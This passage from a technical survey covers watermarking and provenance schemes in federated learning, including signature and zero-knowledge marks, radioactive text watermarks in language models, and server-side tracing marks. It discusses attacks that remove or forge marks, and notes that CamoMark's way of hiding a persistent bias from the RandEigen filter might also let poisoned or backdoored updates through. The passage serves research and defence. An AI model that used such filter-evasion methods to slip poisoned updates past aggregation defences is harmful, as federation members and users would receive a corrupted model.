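Merkle-Sign still relies heavily on the server, which sees every key and decides whose keys to include. A participant can prove to an outsider only that the server listed it before publishing the model.

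### Binding the mark to a signature

FedSOV lets participants make repeated claims without using up a secret. Each participant creates a private key for digitally signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The server joins all the public keys into one list and hashes it. Every participant then embeds this hash in the model's normalisation layers, using FedIPR's method.

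A verifier reads the bits from the suspect model and compares them with the hash of the list of public keys. It then sends the claimant a random message to sign. The mark, the matrix for reading it and the list can all be public, and only the private keys stay secret. A forger would need either someone else's private key or a list that includes the forger's own key and hashes to the bits in the model. The forger can't reuse an old signature, because the verifier picks a new message each time.

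Training and tampering introduce errors, so the verifier has to tolerate some wrong bits, and a forger can exploit that tolerance twice. For a 2,048-bit mark, the FedSOV paper requires about 82.1 percent of the bits to be correct, which allows about 365 errors. A forger could flip 365 bits in a stolen copy to match the hash of its own list, and the verifier would accept another 365 mismatches. The forgery can therefore succeed if the forger's hash differs from the original in at most 730 places. An unrelated hash differs in about 1,024 on average, with a standard deviation of about 23, so the forger needs a result 13 standard deviations below the average. The probability is about $2^{-128}$ per attempt, or 3 in $10^{39}$.

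Because all participants share one mark, the number of participants hardly affects detection. In the team's experiments, the detection rate stayed above 99 percent as the federation grew, while the rate for FedIPR's separate 100-bit marks fell towards 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

However, a public mark is easier to attack. When the researchers added random noise to the marked parameters of ResNet-18 until the 2,048-bit check failed, the model lost at least 16 points of accuracy. A thief with some training data could try the subtler attack of rerunning the planting procedure with different target bits. The researchers did not test this attack, and they assume in their security argument that a thief cannot change more than the tolerated number of bits without ruining the model.

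### Proving knowledge of a secret

The same team replaced the signature with a zero-knowledge proof, a dialogue that convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing anything about it. In *FedZKP* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), each participant picks a random table of zeros and ones, $A$, a secret string $s$, and a secret error string $e$ with a fixed number of ones. It publishes $A$ and

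$$y = A\,s \oplus e$$

where the arithmetic keeps only whether each sum is odd or even, and $\oplus$ flips a bit wherever $e$ has a one. Without the errors, anyone could find $s$ by solving ordinary equations. With them, a forger doesn't know which equations are false, and cryptographers believe that the effort grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The server hashes everyone's $A$ and $y$ into the shared mark. Participants check that their own entries are included and that the server has not added one for itself.

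A claimant first shows that the published entries match the mark, within a tolerance like FedSOV's. Then the dialogue begins. In each round the claimant draws two new random strings, $v$ and $f$, and a random shuffle $\pi$, and commits to three values, as if sealing them in envelopes:

$$t_0 = A\,v \oplus f, \qquad t_1 = \pi(f), \qquad t_2 = \pi(f \oplus e)$$

The shuffle goes into the first envelope with $t_0$. The verifier then chooses two envelopes at random for the claimant to open:

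- With $t_0$ and $t_1$, the verifier removes $f$ and checks that the remainder is something $A$ can produce.
- With $t_0$ and $t_2$, it does the same after adding $y$, which leaves $A(v \oplus s)$.
- With $t_1$ and $t_2$, it obtains a shuffled version of $e$ and counts the ones.

The random strings and the shuffle hide the secrets in every case. Someone who doesn't know the secrets can prepare for at most two of the three choices, so they pass a round with probability at most two thirds. Their chance of passing all 300 rounds is at most about $10^{-53}$. With a table of 600 rows, the claimant needed about 2.2 seconds to generate such a proof and the verifier about 18 seconds to check it.

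FedZKP rules out much the same forgeries as FedSOV, but a FedSOV signature is more useful to a court that wants a lasting record, because anyone can check it years later. A recording of FedZKP's zero-knowledge dialogue convinces only people who trust that the verifier chose the challenges at random, since someone who knows them in advance can fabricate a successful dialogue.

Both schemes assume that participants follow the rules and that the server builds the list honestly. Neither shows that the owner of a listed key did any training.

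### One mark for the whole group

In FedSOV and FedZKP, any participant can make a claim alone. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking*, which Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas published in February 2026, deliberately prevents this. $K$ participants embed one shared mark, and at least $t$ of them must cooperate to check it. In a consortium of five hospitals with $t = 3$, any three can together show where a model came from, but no single hospital can claim the model or use the key to remove the mark.

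The key $\tau$ is a long list of random numbers. A trusted dealer, or a protocol among the participants, splits it using Shamir secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the single number 5 and $t$ is 2. The dealer draws a random line that has height 5 at zero, such as $5 + 3x$, and gives participants 1, 2 and 3 its heights at those points, which are 8, 11 and 14. One share reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through one point can have any height at zero. Any two shares fix the line, so participants 1 and 2 can recover the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. For a larger $t$, the dealer uses a curve of higher degree.

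The three participants can also plant the secret without reconstructing it. The combination 3 × 8 − 3 × 11 + 14 also equals 5, so they add 24, −33 and 14 to their updates, all scaled by the same factor. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum. If the participants' trained models are $\theta_k$ and the common factor is $c_{\text{tot}}$, the new global model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k + \frac{c_{\text{tot}}}{K}\,\tau$$

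The factor $c_{\text{tot}}$ sums one contribution from each participant, so it tends to grow with the number of participants and offset the division by $K$.

To check a suspect model $\theta$, the group measures how closely its parameters point in the direction of $\tau$, and compares the result with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for unmarked models:

$$z = \frac{\cos(\theta, \tau) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

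A model passes if $z$ is at least 4, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. On CIFAR-10, $\sigma$ was about 0.01, so a cosine similarity of roughly 0.04 is enough. Each participant multiplies the suspect parameters by its own share and contributes only the total. The group combines these totals as it would combine the shares, so $\tau$ stays secret.

That secrecy makes the result less useful to a court, because a dishonest group could invent totals that give a high $z$. The dealer can publish a commitment to $\tau$ before training, but at least $t$ participants must reconstruct the key to check it. If they show the key to the court, the court could then remove the mark. Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas assume that participants follow the protocol, and do not consider groups that lie.

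A successful check supports the claim that a group trained the model, which is different from showing that a particular member took part. It doesn't identify which members did useful work, and a hospital in a dispute with all its partners can't prove anything on its own.

Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas trained ResNet-18 on three sets of small photographs with 4 to 128 participants. The shared mark stayed above the threshold throughout. Separate marks for each participant fell below it with 16 or more participants, even at four times the strength setting. With 32 participants, the shared mark reduced accuracy by at most about 0.3 points.

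The mark also survived the removal of 90 percent of the parameters and rounding to four bits. An attacker who had watched the global model change during training could estimate the key, but using the estimate to push $z$ below 4 badly damaged the model. Only distillation, in which a thief trains a new network to imitate the old one's answers, reliably removed the mark. It produced poor models when the thief had less than 20 percent of the training data.

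That is only modest protection against insiders. In a federation of five equal hospitals, each holds 20 percent of the data. Two together hold 40 percent, more than any attacker had in the tests, even though a legitimate check requires three hospitals. The experiments also gave all participants similar data, which real hospitals rarely have.

### Proving participation without a watermark

*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) lets participants prove they took part without changing the model. After the server combines the updates, the participants who are still online sign the new global model, each with a share of a signing key. The server merges these partial signatures into one, which it can do only if enough participants have signed. The server also gives the participants a common random secret, and gives the company that will run the model a value for testing that secret.

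Later, a participant sends the company a hash of the model it helped train. If the company's model has the same hash, the participant presents the joint signature and answers a disguised challenge that requires the common secret. The company learns that the claimant holds the group's credentials, but not which member it is or whether the same member has asked before. A watermark match alone does not provide this anonymity. The signature also shows that a known minimum number of participants endorsed exactly this model. The scheme added 0.97 seconds to each training round, and a proof took 0.06 seconds.

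However, all participants in a round hold the same signature and secret, so any of them could share both with an outsider, who would then pass the check. In the main design, the server generates the secret, so it could pass too. İşler and colleagues leave harmful updates out of scope, so a participant that sent useless or damaging updates receives the same credentials as everyone else.

| Question | Merkle-Sign | FedSOV and FedZKP | Threshold watermark | FedPoP |
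|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants the mark? | The server | All participants together | All participants together | Nobody |
| Who holds the key? | Each participant, and the server | Each participant holds a private credential; the mark is public | Each participant holds a share | All participants in the round hold the same secret |
| Who runs the check? | A community of public checkers | An outside verifier | Any $t$ participants | The company running the model |
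| What access does the check need? | Queries or parameters, depending on the mark | Parameters | Parameters | The exact model |
| Who must be honest? | The server, and most of the checkers | The participants, the server and the verifier | The participants and the server during training; the group that runs the check | The server, the company, and all but a limited number of participants |

FedPoP works only on an exact copy of the model. If a thief changes even one parameter, for example by fine-tuning or pruning the copy, the hash changes and the check fails at the first step, whereas the threshold watermark survived heavy pruning. The company must also compare the hashes truthfully, which a thief has no reason to do. The scheme is better suited to a cooperative company, such as one that has been asked to delete someone's data and first needs to know whether that person took part in the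 training.

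## Watermarked training data and a server that filters it out

The schemes described so far plant a mark in the model or, like FedPoP, use no mark. A participant can also mark its training data and then train in the ordinary way. A model that learns from the data picks up a trace of the mark, which the participant can later test for in a suspect model. Most of this work concerns language models, because developers already had a watermark for recognising machine-written text.

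### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random. The best-known text watermark tilts that draw. A hash function combines a secret key with the last few tokens, and the result picks out a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as the "green list" for that position. The generator then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. If the green tokens together had probability $q$ before, they now have

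$$q' = \frac{e^{\delta} q}{e^{\delta} q + 1 - q}$$

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) use $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 3$ in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. When the model has no preference among tokens, these settings raise the total probability of the green tokens from 25 to 87 percent. When the model is nearly certain of a token that isn't green, and the green tokens have a total probability of 0.1 percent, the settings raise it to only 2 percent, so the text stays readable. The green list changes with the context. It might include "admitted" but not "hospitalised" after "the patient was", and the reverse after another phrase.

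Someone with the key can recompute the list at each position and count the green tokens. The p-value comes from the same coin-toss calculation as for a parameter mark, except that each token of an unmarked text is green with probability $\gamma$ instead of one half. With $\gamma = 0.25$, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 250 green ones, and chance alone would produce 300 or more about 2 times in 10,000.

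### Testing a model for the trace

A model trained on watermarked text learns some of the watermark's bias toward certain tokens. Sander and colleagues call this radioactivity, a term other researchers coined in 2020 for images altered to leave a detectable trace in any classifier trained on them.

Counting green tokens in the suspect model's own writing works poorly. The green lists for two different contexts are unrelated, so the model shows the bias only after phrases that appeared in the marked text it was trained on. Sander and colleagues therefore feed marked text into the suspect model, note which token it predicts at each position, and count how many predictions are green. With the 225,000 predictions they score, a green share of 25.5 percent instead of the expected 25 would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100 million.

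The experiment used a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. When 1 percent of the pairs were watermarked and the owner had kept those texts, the p-value fell below $10^{-30}$. An owner who could only send prompts and read the answers still got a p-value below $10^{-10}$. An owner who no longer had the exact texts, and tested with similar watermarked ones, needed about 5 percent watermarked data and access to the model's predictions to get below $10^{-5}$.

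This test is attractive because its false positive rate is known in advance. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, criticise the usual alternative, which looks for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on a document. Judging those signs requires a comparison with the same model trained without the document, and retraining a large model for that is too expensive. They list watermarked training data among the sound alternatives. If the owner draws the key at random, a model that was not trained on the marked text should favour the key's green lists only by chance.

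The test can wrongly flag models that have never seen marked text. When Sander and colleagues counted repeated phrases, and phrases that the model could copy from its prompt, such models got average p-values below $10^{-30}$. Counting each phrase only once, and skipping those already in the prompt, brought the average back to between 0.42 and 0.46, close to the expected 0.5. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a subtler error. If an owner generates several versions of a text and keeps the one with the most green tokens, a similar model that never trained on that text will tend to predict the same natural continuations, and so will score too high.

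The test also assumes that the owner can get a prediction after every token of a chosen text, which an ordinary chat service doesn't offer directly. Newer methods work from the model's answers alone. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) concentrates on positions where the model is uncertain, because a small learned preference can change its choice there. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) makes small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. It can detect these pairs in generated text even when marked data makes up less than 5 percent of the fine-tuning tokens. The edits preserve the meaning and most of the text, which matters to an owner who cannot let a language model rewrite its documents. *TextSeal* (2026) uses the prediction test to find out whether a competitor trained a model on another model's marked outputs.

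### Thirty participants and a server that filters

In all of these experiments one party did the training. In October 2025, Huang and colleagues tested the same kind of mark with 30 participants in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*. Two participants, with 6.6 percent of the data, kept their prompts but had a language model write new answers or continuations, marked with a shared key. The other 28 trained on ordinary text. A hospital that rewrote patient records this way would risk introducing errors, so the method suits data that a participant can safely rewrite.

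The global models came from the Pythia family and had up to 410 million parameters. When the server simply averaged the updates, the trace survived in most cases. The researchers then assumed a server operator who wants to hide the source of the model's training data and combines the updates with RandEigen, the robust rule from Lee and colleagues that discards outliers.

| Training data | Model size | p-value with plain averaging | p-value with RandEigen |
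|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 160 million | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.550 |
| C4 (web text) | 410 million | $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.613 |
| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 160 million | $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.231 |
| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 410 million | $5.0 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.282 |

An unmarked model would produce values like those in the last column. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, did not show the mark on C4 even with plain averaging.

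The p-values in the table pool the marked texts of both participants. In separate tests on C4, each participant got a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with the larger model. With the smaller model they got 0.004 and 0.04, and 0.04 is weak evidence.

RandEigen filters updates layer by layer, and on average it let through only 3.5 percent of the marking participants' layer updates. With nine marking participants instead of two, it let through 9.9 percent, and the mark was still not detected (p-value of 0.733).

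Filtering raised the model's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by at most 0.34 percent, even though about half of the discarded updates came from participants without a mark. The increase may have been this small largely because all 30 participants drew their data from the same source, so the remaining updates could stand in for the discarded ones. In a real federation, the server might discard updates from the only hospital that treats children. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the server knows what fraction of participants use marks, and they did not report how the results vary between training runs.

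### Why a stronger mark is easier to filter

Marked updates stand out because machine-written text differs from human text even without a watermark, and because the watermark adds its own bias. To isolate the watermark's effect, Huang and colleagues had all 30 participants train on machine-written text and varied only its strength $\delta$.

| Strength $\delta$ | p-value with plain averaging | p-value with RandEigen | Marked updates that got through |
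|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mark) | 0.268 | 0.201 | 60.2% |
| 1 | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.370 | 21.6% |
| 3 | $1.0 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.274 | 1.0% |
| 5 | $3.4 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.788 | 0.7% |

In the first row there is no watermark to find, but RandEigen always filters at least once, so it discarded about 40 percent of the updates more or less at random. As $\delta$ grows, RandEigen gets better at picking out the marked updates. No tested strength was both weak enough to pass the filter and strong enough to detect afterwards. A very strong mark backfires even with an honest server, because at $\delta = 5$ the text starts to read like loosely connected words and the global model learns it less well.

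A short calculation shows why the filter gains on the mark. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the updates carry a mark that shifts them all by the same vector $v$. The average, which is what reaches the global model, moves by $\epsilon v$. The variance of the updates in the direction of $v$ grows by

$$\epsilon (1 - \epsilon)\, \|v\|^2$$

Suppose ordinary updates have a variance of 1 in that direction and 2 of 30 participants use the mark. A shift of 2 moves the average by 0.13 and raises the variance to 1.25, which is hard to notice. A shift of 8 moves the average by 0.53 and raises the variance to about 5. The larger shift makes the mark in the global model four times as strong but adds sixteen times as much variance, and RandEigen looks for the direction with the largest variance.

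Some watermarks don't bias the word choice, which might help marked updates get past the filter. They use the key to make the random draws, so that each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. Huang and colleagues tested one in their later study, *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (October 2026). The filter accepted 59 percent of the marked updates when everyone trained on text from the same language model. It accepted only 3 percent when the other participants trained on human writing, because it was catching the machine-written text rather than the watermark.

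Older robust aggregation rules were less of a threat to watermarks. Filtering and No-Regret have equally strong guarantees in theory, but they need too much computation to achieve them on large models, and ordinary watermarks survived both. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the p-value for detecting the watermark was about $10^{-59}$ with plain averaging, $5 \times 10^{-27}$ with Filtering, and 0.385 with RandEigen.

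### CamoMark

The same study proposes CamoMark, a method for getting past the filter. A detectable mark needs a consistent bias more than a large one. The filter checks each round separately, while the final test is run on a model that has learned from hundreds of rounds. CamoMark therefore keeps each marked update close to what an unmarked update would probably look like, and lets a small bias build up.

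Huang and colleagues again simulated 30 participants. The server ran RandEigen, and participants without a watermark trained on human-written text. In the main experiments, two participants trained on watermarked text. Each had its own key and tested alone, so each test could draw on only 3.3 percent of the data. In further experiments, two to four participants pooled their keys and their watermarked texts. The table gives the p-values for Alpaca.

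| Model | 3.3% marked, own key | 6.6%, pooled | 10%, pooled | 13.3%, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (410 million parameters) | 0.0169 | $7.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.104 | 0.0251 |
| Qwen (600 million) | 0.0182 | $4.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.11 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| LLaMA (1 billion) | 0.0036 | $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |

This is real progress, because all the ordinary marks failed under the same conditions. But hiding the mark removes most of its strength as evidence, and the result is far weaker than the $10^{-59}$ that an ordinary mark reached in Qwen when the server simply averaged.

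The figures for single participants are less reliable than they look, because each is the median of two participants' p-values, which is the same as their average. For Qwen on Alpaca, Huang and colleagues mention that one participant reached $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If that came from the same run, the other participant's p-value was about 0.036. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the three averages were 0.039, 0.019 and 0.046, all close to the threshold of 0.05.

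Pythia's failure with 10 percent marked data is odd, since it passed with both less and more. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to variability and to the model's limited capacity to memorise. Without error bars, it is hard to tell how often such a failure would recur.

They also checked what happens if someone modifies the model after training. Counting a p-value below 0.05 as a pass, across the three models and two datasets, their results come to this:

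| Later change to the model | Passes at 3.3% marked, own key | Passes at 6.6% marked, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning on unmarked text | 22 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Pruning 20 or 40 percent of the parameters, then retraining | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Distillation | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Pythia accounts for 13 of the 21 failures. In some cases the mark seemed to get stronger. For example, after five more passes over unmarked text, the p-value for Qwen on Alpaca fell from 0.018 to 0.006. Unmarked text shouldn't strengthen a mark, so p-values in this range probably fluctuate by a factor of about three for unrelated reasons. In ordinary fine-tuning, Sander and colleagues found that a second round on human text weakened the evidence, as expected, raising the p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$.

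The distillation result is less reassuring than it appears, because Huang and colleagues started the imitating model as a copy of the global model, which already had the watermark. Training a new network from scratch to imitate the global model, the attack that removed the threshold watermark, would be a harder test.

CamoMark had little effect on model quality in five of the six settings, where accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed within about 1.5 points of the unmarked baseline. In the sixth, Qwen on Alpaca, accuracy fell from 34.9 to 27.9 percent. Huang and colleagues attribute the small losses they saw to the RandEigen filter, but the same model scored 33.2 percent with RandEigen and an ordinary watermark, so the filter explains only part of this drop.

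Uneven data makes it easier for participants to get a watermark past the server's filter. When participants held different mixtures of the two datasets, ordinary updates varied more, which made the watermarked ones harder for the server to pick out. RandEigen then discarded every update in some rounds, which made it useless to the server. Against a weaker rule designed for uneven data, CamoMark's p-value in Pythia was $8.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with the most uneven split and 0.01 with the most even one. Real federations usually have uneven data, so the server in the main experiments may be harder to evade than most real ones.

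### Thirty parties and a threshold of 0.05

A p-value of 0.0182 means that a model without the mark would do this well about once in 55 tests. Whether that is convincing depends on how many tests people run. Suppose 30 parties who had nothing to do with a model each test it for their own mark and accept anything below 0.05. On average 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 of them will find a match. The chance that at least one does is

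$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

To reduce that chance to about 5 percent, each party would have to require a p-value below 0.05 / 30, or about 0.0017. None of CamoMark's six results for single participants meets that standard. The pooled result of $5.11 \times 10^{-11}$ meets it easily, since a billion uninvolved parties would produce only about 0.05 matches at that level.

A participant who has a specific reason to suspect one model and tests it once doesn't need to correct for tests that other people run. But a court hears mainly from people who found a match, so it should ask how many others looked for one. It should also ask how many models the participant tested, because a participant could test hundreds and report only one.

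The court should also ask how the claimant chose the key. Huang and colleagues picked keys for which the model gave a p-value of about 0.5 before training, so that a p-value that was already low by chance could not make the results look better. A participant in a real federation can do the same, because it receives the starting model. It could publish a commitment to the key, as in Merkle-Sign, and report both the starting and final p-values.

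Pooling keys makes the evidence stronger but less specific, because a match then shows that the model learned from the group's marked text but not whose text it was. Even a match on one participant's key doesn't prove that the suspect model came from the federation, since anyone who obtained the marked text could have trained on it. The match also doesn't establish whether the use was forbidden, which depends on what the participants agreed. In their ethics discussion, Huang and colleagues name false attribution as a main risk and present the p-value as statistical evidence, not as proof of ownership or a legal violation.

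A missing mark proves even less. RandEigen discards updates layer by layer, so it tends to remove updates to the layers that carry most of the mark while keeping others. The model can therefore learn useful things from a participant's data without showing any trace of the key.

### The same opening for poisoned updates

Lee and colleagues originally built RandEigen as a defence against harmful participants, and they report that it stopped ten poisoning attacks. A server that runs it for that reason will also erase ordinary marks, so participants who find their marks gone cannot conclude that the server meant to hide anything.

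They also cannot ask for a filter that lets marks through, because this kind of filter cannot distinguish a mark from a poisoned update. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might do harm without shifting the average much in any one step, and leave such attacks to future work. CamoMark shows that a participant can get a persistent hidden bias past RandEigen. That bias affects only word choice, and Huang and colleagues did not try to get anything harmful through the same way, but they cite earlier work in which small, persistent changes got backdoors past weaker robust rules. Until someone tests this, a federation should assume that a method for getting marks past its filter may also work for poisoned updates.

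The server could exempt participants from filtering if they declare that they use watermarks, but an attacker could make the same declaration. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from singling out watermarked updates, but it would also disable the defence against poisoning.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, try to recover some of that defence. Each participant encrypts its update and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the update is not too large and does not point too far from a public reference direction. In one test on small photographs, an attack cut the model's accuracy from 83.8 to 19.5 percent, and the proofs restored it to 80.1 percent. Such limits catch crude attacks but cannot reveal the purpose of an update that stays within them, so a subtle watermark would pass and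 a subtly poisoned update might too.

### Keyed marks in images

The same scheme also marks the participants' images, using a method largely unrelated to radioactivity. The data owner combines a record of when and where an image originated with the identifier of a station that monitors the frequency of the local power grid. A keyed hash turns this information into a 64-bit string, which nobody can compute without the owner's secret key. A neural network hides the bits in the image. To check an image, a second network extracts the bits, and the service that keeps the time-and-place records recomputes the hash and compares it with the extracted bits.

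This check examines only the images. If a stolen dataset is found, the owner can show that its images carry a mark made with the owner's key. The owner can't use the check if a company trains on the images but keeps its dataset private and releases only the model. To detect that training, the owner would need a mark that leaves a trace in the trained model, as the text watermarks do.

| Question | Marked text with a shared key | CamoMark | Keyed images |
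|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants the mark? | The marking participants, in their own text | The marking participants, in their text, while keeping their updates inconspicuous | The data owner, in each image |
| Who holds the key? | The marking participants together | Each marking participant, unless they pool their keys | The owner and the service that keeps the records |
| Who runs the check? | The marking participants | Each marking participant, or the group | The record service |
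| What access does the check need? | The model's predictions on the marked text | The model's predictions on the marked text | The images |
| Who must be honest? | The server, which must not filter out the marks; the claimant, about the key and the number of tests | The claimant, about the key and the number of tests | The owner and the record service |

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their check could find unmarked images in a marked set. In one test they replaced 100 of 1,000 marked images with unmarked ones, and in another they added 100 unmarked images. The check found every unmarked image and raised no false alarms. It could help a federation ensure that participants train only on approved images, but someone would have to inspect the images, which federated learning normally avoids. Marking the images lowered accuracy on the photographs by 0.2 points.

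The risk of a chance match depends on how many wrong bits the check allows. Liu and colleagues describe a check that requires all 64 bits to match, which a forger guessing without the key would pass once in $2^{64}$ tries. But after ordinary JPEG compression, their network recovered about 98 percent of the bits. If the errors are independent, only about 28 percent of compressed images would still match exactly. A check that allowed up to eight wrong bits would accept nearly all of them, and a guesser would still pass only about 2.8 times in ten billion tries, as with a 64-bit parameter mark.

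A determined thief can do better than guess by using a published removal attack that regenerates each image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. When Liu and colleagues ran this attack, the share of marks they could detect fell from 100 to 2 percent, at a threshold that falsely flags 1 percent of unmarked images. They argue that the attack does not fully succeed, because it leaves visible differences in the background. Those differences would matter to someone who wants to pass off a photograph as the original, but may not matter to someone who wants training data.

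The marks can also point to the wrong person. Nothing ties the 64 bits to the image's content, so an attacker who extracts a valid mark from a leaked image can hide it in an unrelated one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding a fingerprint of the image's content to the hash. For now, a valid mark shows that someone with the key once vouched for a time and a place, but they may have done so for a different image.

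## Server marks for ownership and for tracing leaks

A participant's mark has to survive averaging, and perhaps a filter, before it reaches the global model. The server can add a mark after combining the updates, so nothing dilutes it until the next round. A server that owns the model or acts for the owner also has a reason to add one, because every participant receives a working copy and could sell it.

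### One mark in every copy

The server plants and refreshes WAFFLE's trigger mark, so the participants don't have to do anything. In *WAFFLE*, Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020) tested whether the refreshing is necessary. They divided two standard image sets among 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round, and used 100 triggers. When the server marked the model only at the start, the trigger success rate fell to between 14 and 31 percent by the end of training. When the server also refreshed the mark during training, the final rate was about 99 percent. They require a rate of at least 47 percent to claim ownership, which a model guessing among ten labels would reach with a probability below $2^{-64}$.

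Marking only the finished model would not work either, because a participant could keep its copy from the previous round, which is unmarked and almost as accurate.

A single thief could not remove the mark without losing more than 5 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, participants who pooled about a tenth of all the training data could remove it by reconstructing likely triggers and training the model to ignore them. Tekgul and colleagues consider such pooling unrealistic among thousands of phones, but in a federation of ten equal hospitals, each hospital holds a tenth of the data and might be able to remove the mark alone.

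Besides an honest server, the scheme assumes that participants neither poison the model nor plant marks of their own.

A watermark match shows the owner that a suspect model came from the federation, but not who leaked it. All participants hold identical copies, so every copy gives the same answers to the trigger inputs. To trace a leak, the server has to give each participant a slightly different copy, and the differences have to survive the next round of averaging.

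### FedTracker

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, combine a common trigger mark for ownership with an individual parameter mark for tracing. After each aggregation the server does the following:

1. It refreshes the common trigger mark in the global model.
2. It makes one copy of the model for each participant.
3. It trains a different 128-bit string into each copy's normalisation layers, using a secret matrix as FedIPR's participants do.
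4. It sends each participant its own copy.

The trigger mark needed a new planting method, because WAFFLE's retraining ruins some networks. In an AlexNet with normalisation layers and ten participants, Shao and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 86.8 to 27.9 percent. Those layers adjust to the statistics of the images passing through them, and artificial trigger images have very different statistics from photographs. FedTracker therefore freezes the normalisation layers while it plants the triggers. It also stops the planting from undoing earlier training. Let $m$ be the total change that past rounds have made to the parameters, and $u$ the change that would strengthen the mark. If the two point in opposing directions, meaning that $u \cdot m < 0$, the server uses

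$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot m}{\|m\|^2}\, m$$

which removes the part of $u$ that runs against $m$. With $m = (2, 0)$ and $u = (-0.3, 0.4)$, the corrected change is $(0, 0.4)$. Accuracy then stayed within one point of an unmarked model.

To trace a leak, the server reads the suspect model with each participant's matrix and calculates a score. Simply counting correct bits can produce ties, so the score also considers how clearly each bit comes out:

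$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j} \min(\delta,\ t_{ij}\, b_{ij})$$

Here $b_{ij}$ and $t_{ij}$ are the sum and the target for bit $j$ of participant $i$, as in FedIPR's loss, and $\delta$ caps how much any one bit can add to the score. The server suspects the participant with the highest score. With 10 to 50 participants, this method identified the right holder of every copy. Counting bits did equally well in most settings, but in a ResNet-18 with 30 participants it identified the right holder for only 23 percent of copies.

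Another team, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), got much worse results from FedTracker in *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, where it traced only 50 to 60 percent of copies on CIFAR-10. Both teams used AlexNet with ten participants, so the gap probably comes from the implementation or the training settings. A federation should measure FedTracker's tracing rate on its own model before relying on it.

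FedTracker also needs the suspect model's parameters to trace a leak. The owner can establish ownership by querying an online service, but has to persuade or compel the operator to hand over the model before tracing the leak.

### TraMark

Xu and colleagues designed TraMark to trace a leak through queries alone. Individual trigger marks are harder to keep separate than individual bit strings, because averaging would blend the planted behaviours in every round. TraMark avoids this by leaving a small part of the model out of the averaging.

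The first half of the training rounds proceeds normally. The server then picks the 1 percent of parameters closest to zero, which matter least to the task, and reserves them for marks. If $\Delta_i$ is the update from participant $i$, its next copy is

$$\tilde\theta_i = \theta_i + M_m \odot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k + M_w \odot \Delta_i$$

where the mask $M_w$ is 1 for the reserved parameters and 0 for all others, $M_m$ is the reverse, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose two participants change an ordinary parameter by 0.02 and 0.04. Both of their new copies move by 0.03. If the parameter is in the reserved region, one copy moves by 0.02 and the other by 0.04, and the server then trains each participant's triggers into that region only.

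In the main tests, each of ten participants had a different handwritten digit as its trigger, with 100 example images. For instance, one participant's copy of the model recognised threes, although its real task was to classify photographs. To trace a copy, the server tests it on all ten digits and names the participant whose digit it recognises best. This worked for 99.58 percent of copies on average, and accuracy on the photograph task fell by 0.54 points. But halving the number of reserved parameters reduced the tracing rate to 84 percent, and halving the number of trigger images reduced it to 54 percent.

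Every participant needs its own output label, so a ten-label classifier with more than ten participants needs extra outputs. Xu and colleagues added ten outputs to one model and could still trace every copy. They also traced every copy of a 1,000-label image classifier in a federation of 100 participants.

A more serious problem is that the check has no minimum score. Xu and colleagues put the false positive rate at $1/r$ for a model with $r$ labels, which is the chance that an unrelated model matches one particular suspect. But if a server with ten labels and ten participants checks every participant without a prior suspect, one label will always score highest, so the server will identify someone even if the model is unrelated. The server should first require a success rate that an unmarked model would almost never reach.

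TraMark also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server needs each participant's changes to the reserved parameters, whereas FedTracker needs only the combined update.

### When participants combine their copies

Two participants can average their copies, parameter by parameter. This takes no training data and almost no computation, and it barely affects accuracy. A single company could do it by joining under two names. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that averaging copies with separate trigger marks damaged the marks more than the other attacks they compared. Participants can also locate TraMark's marks by comparing their copies, because the copies are identical outside the reserved region, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

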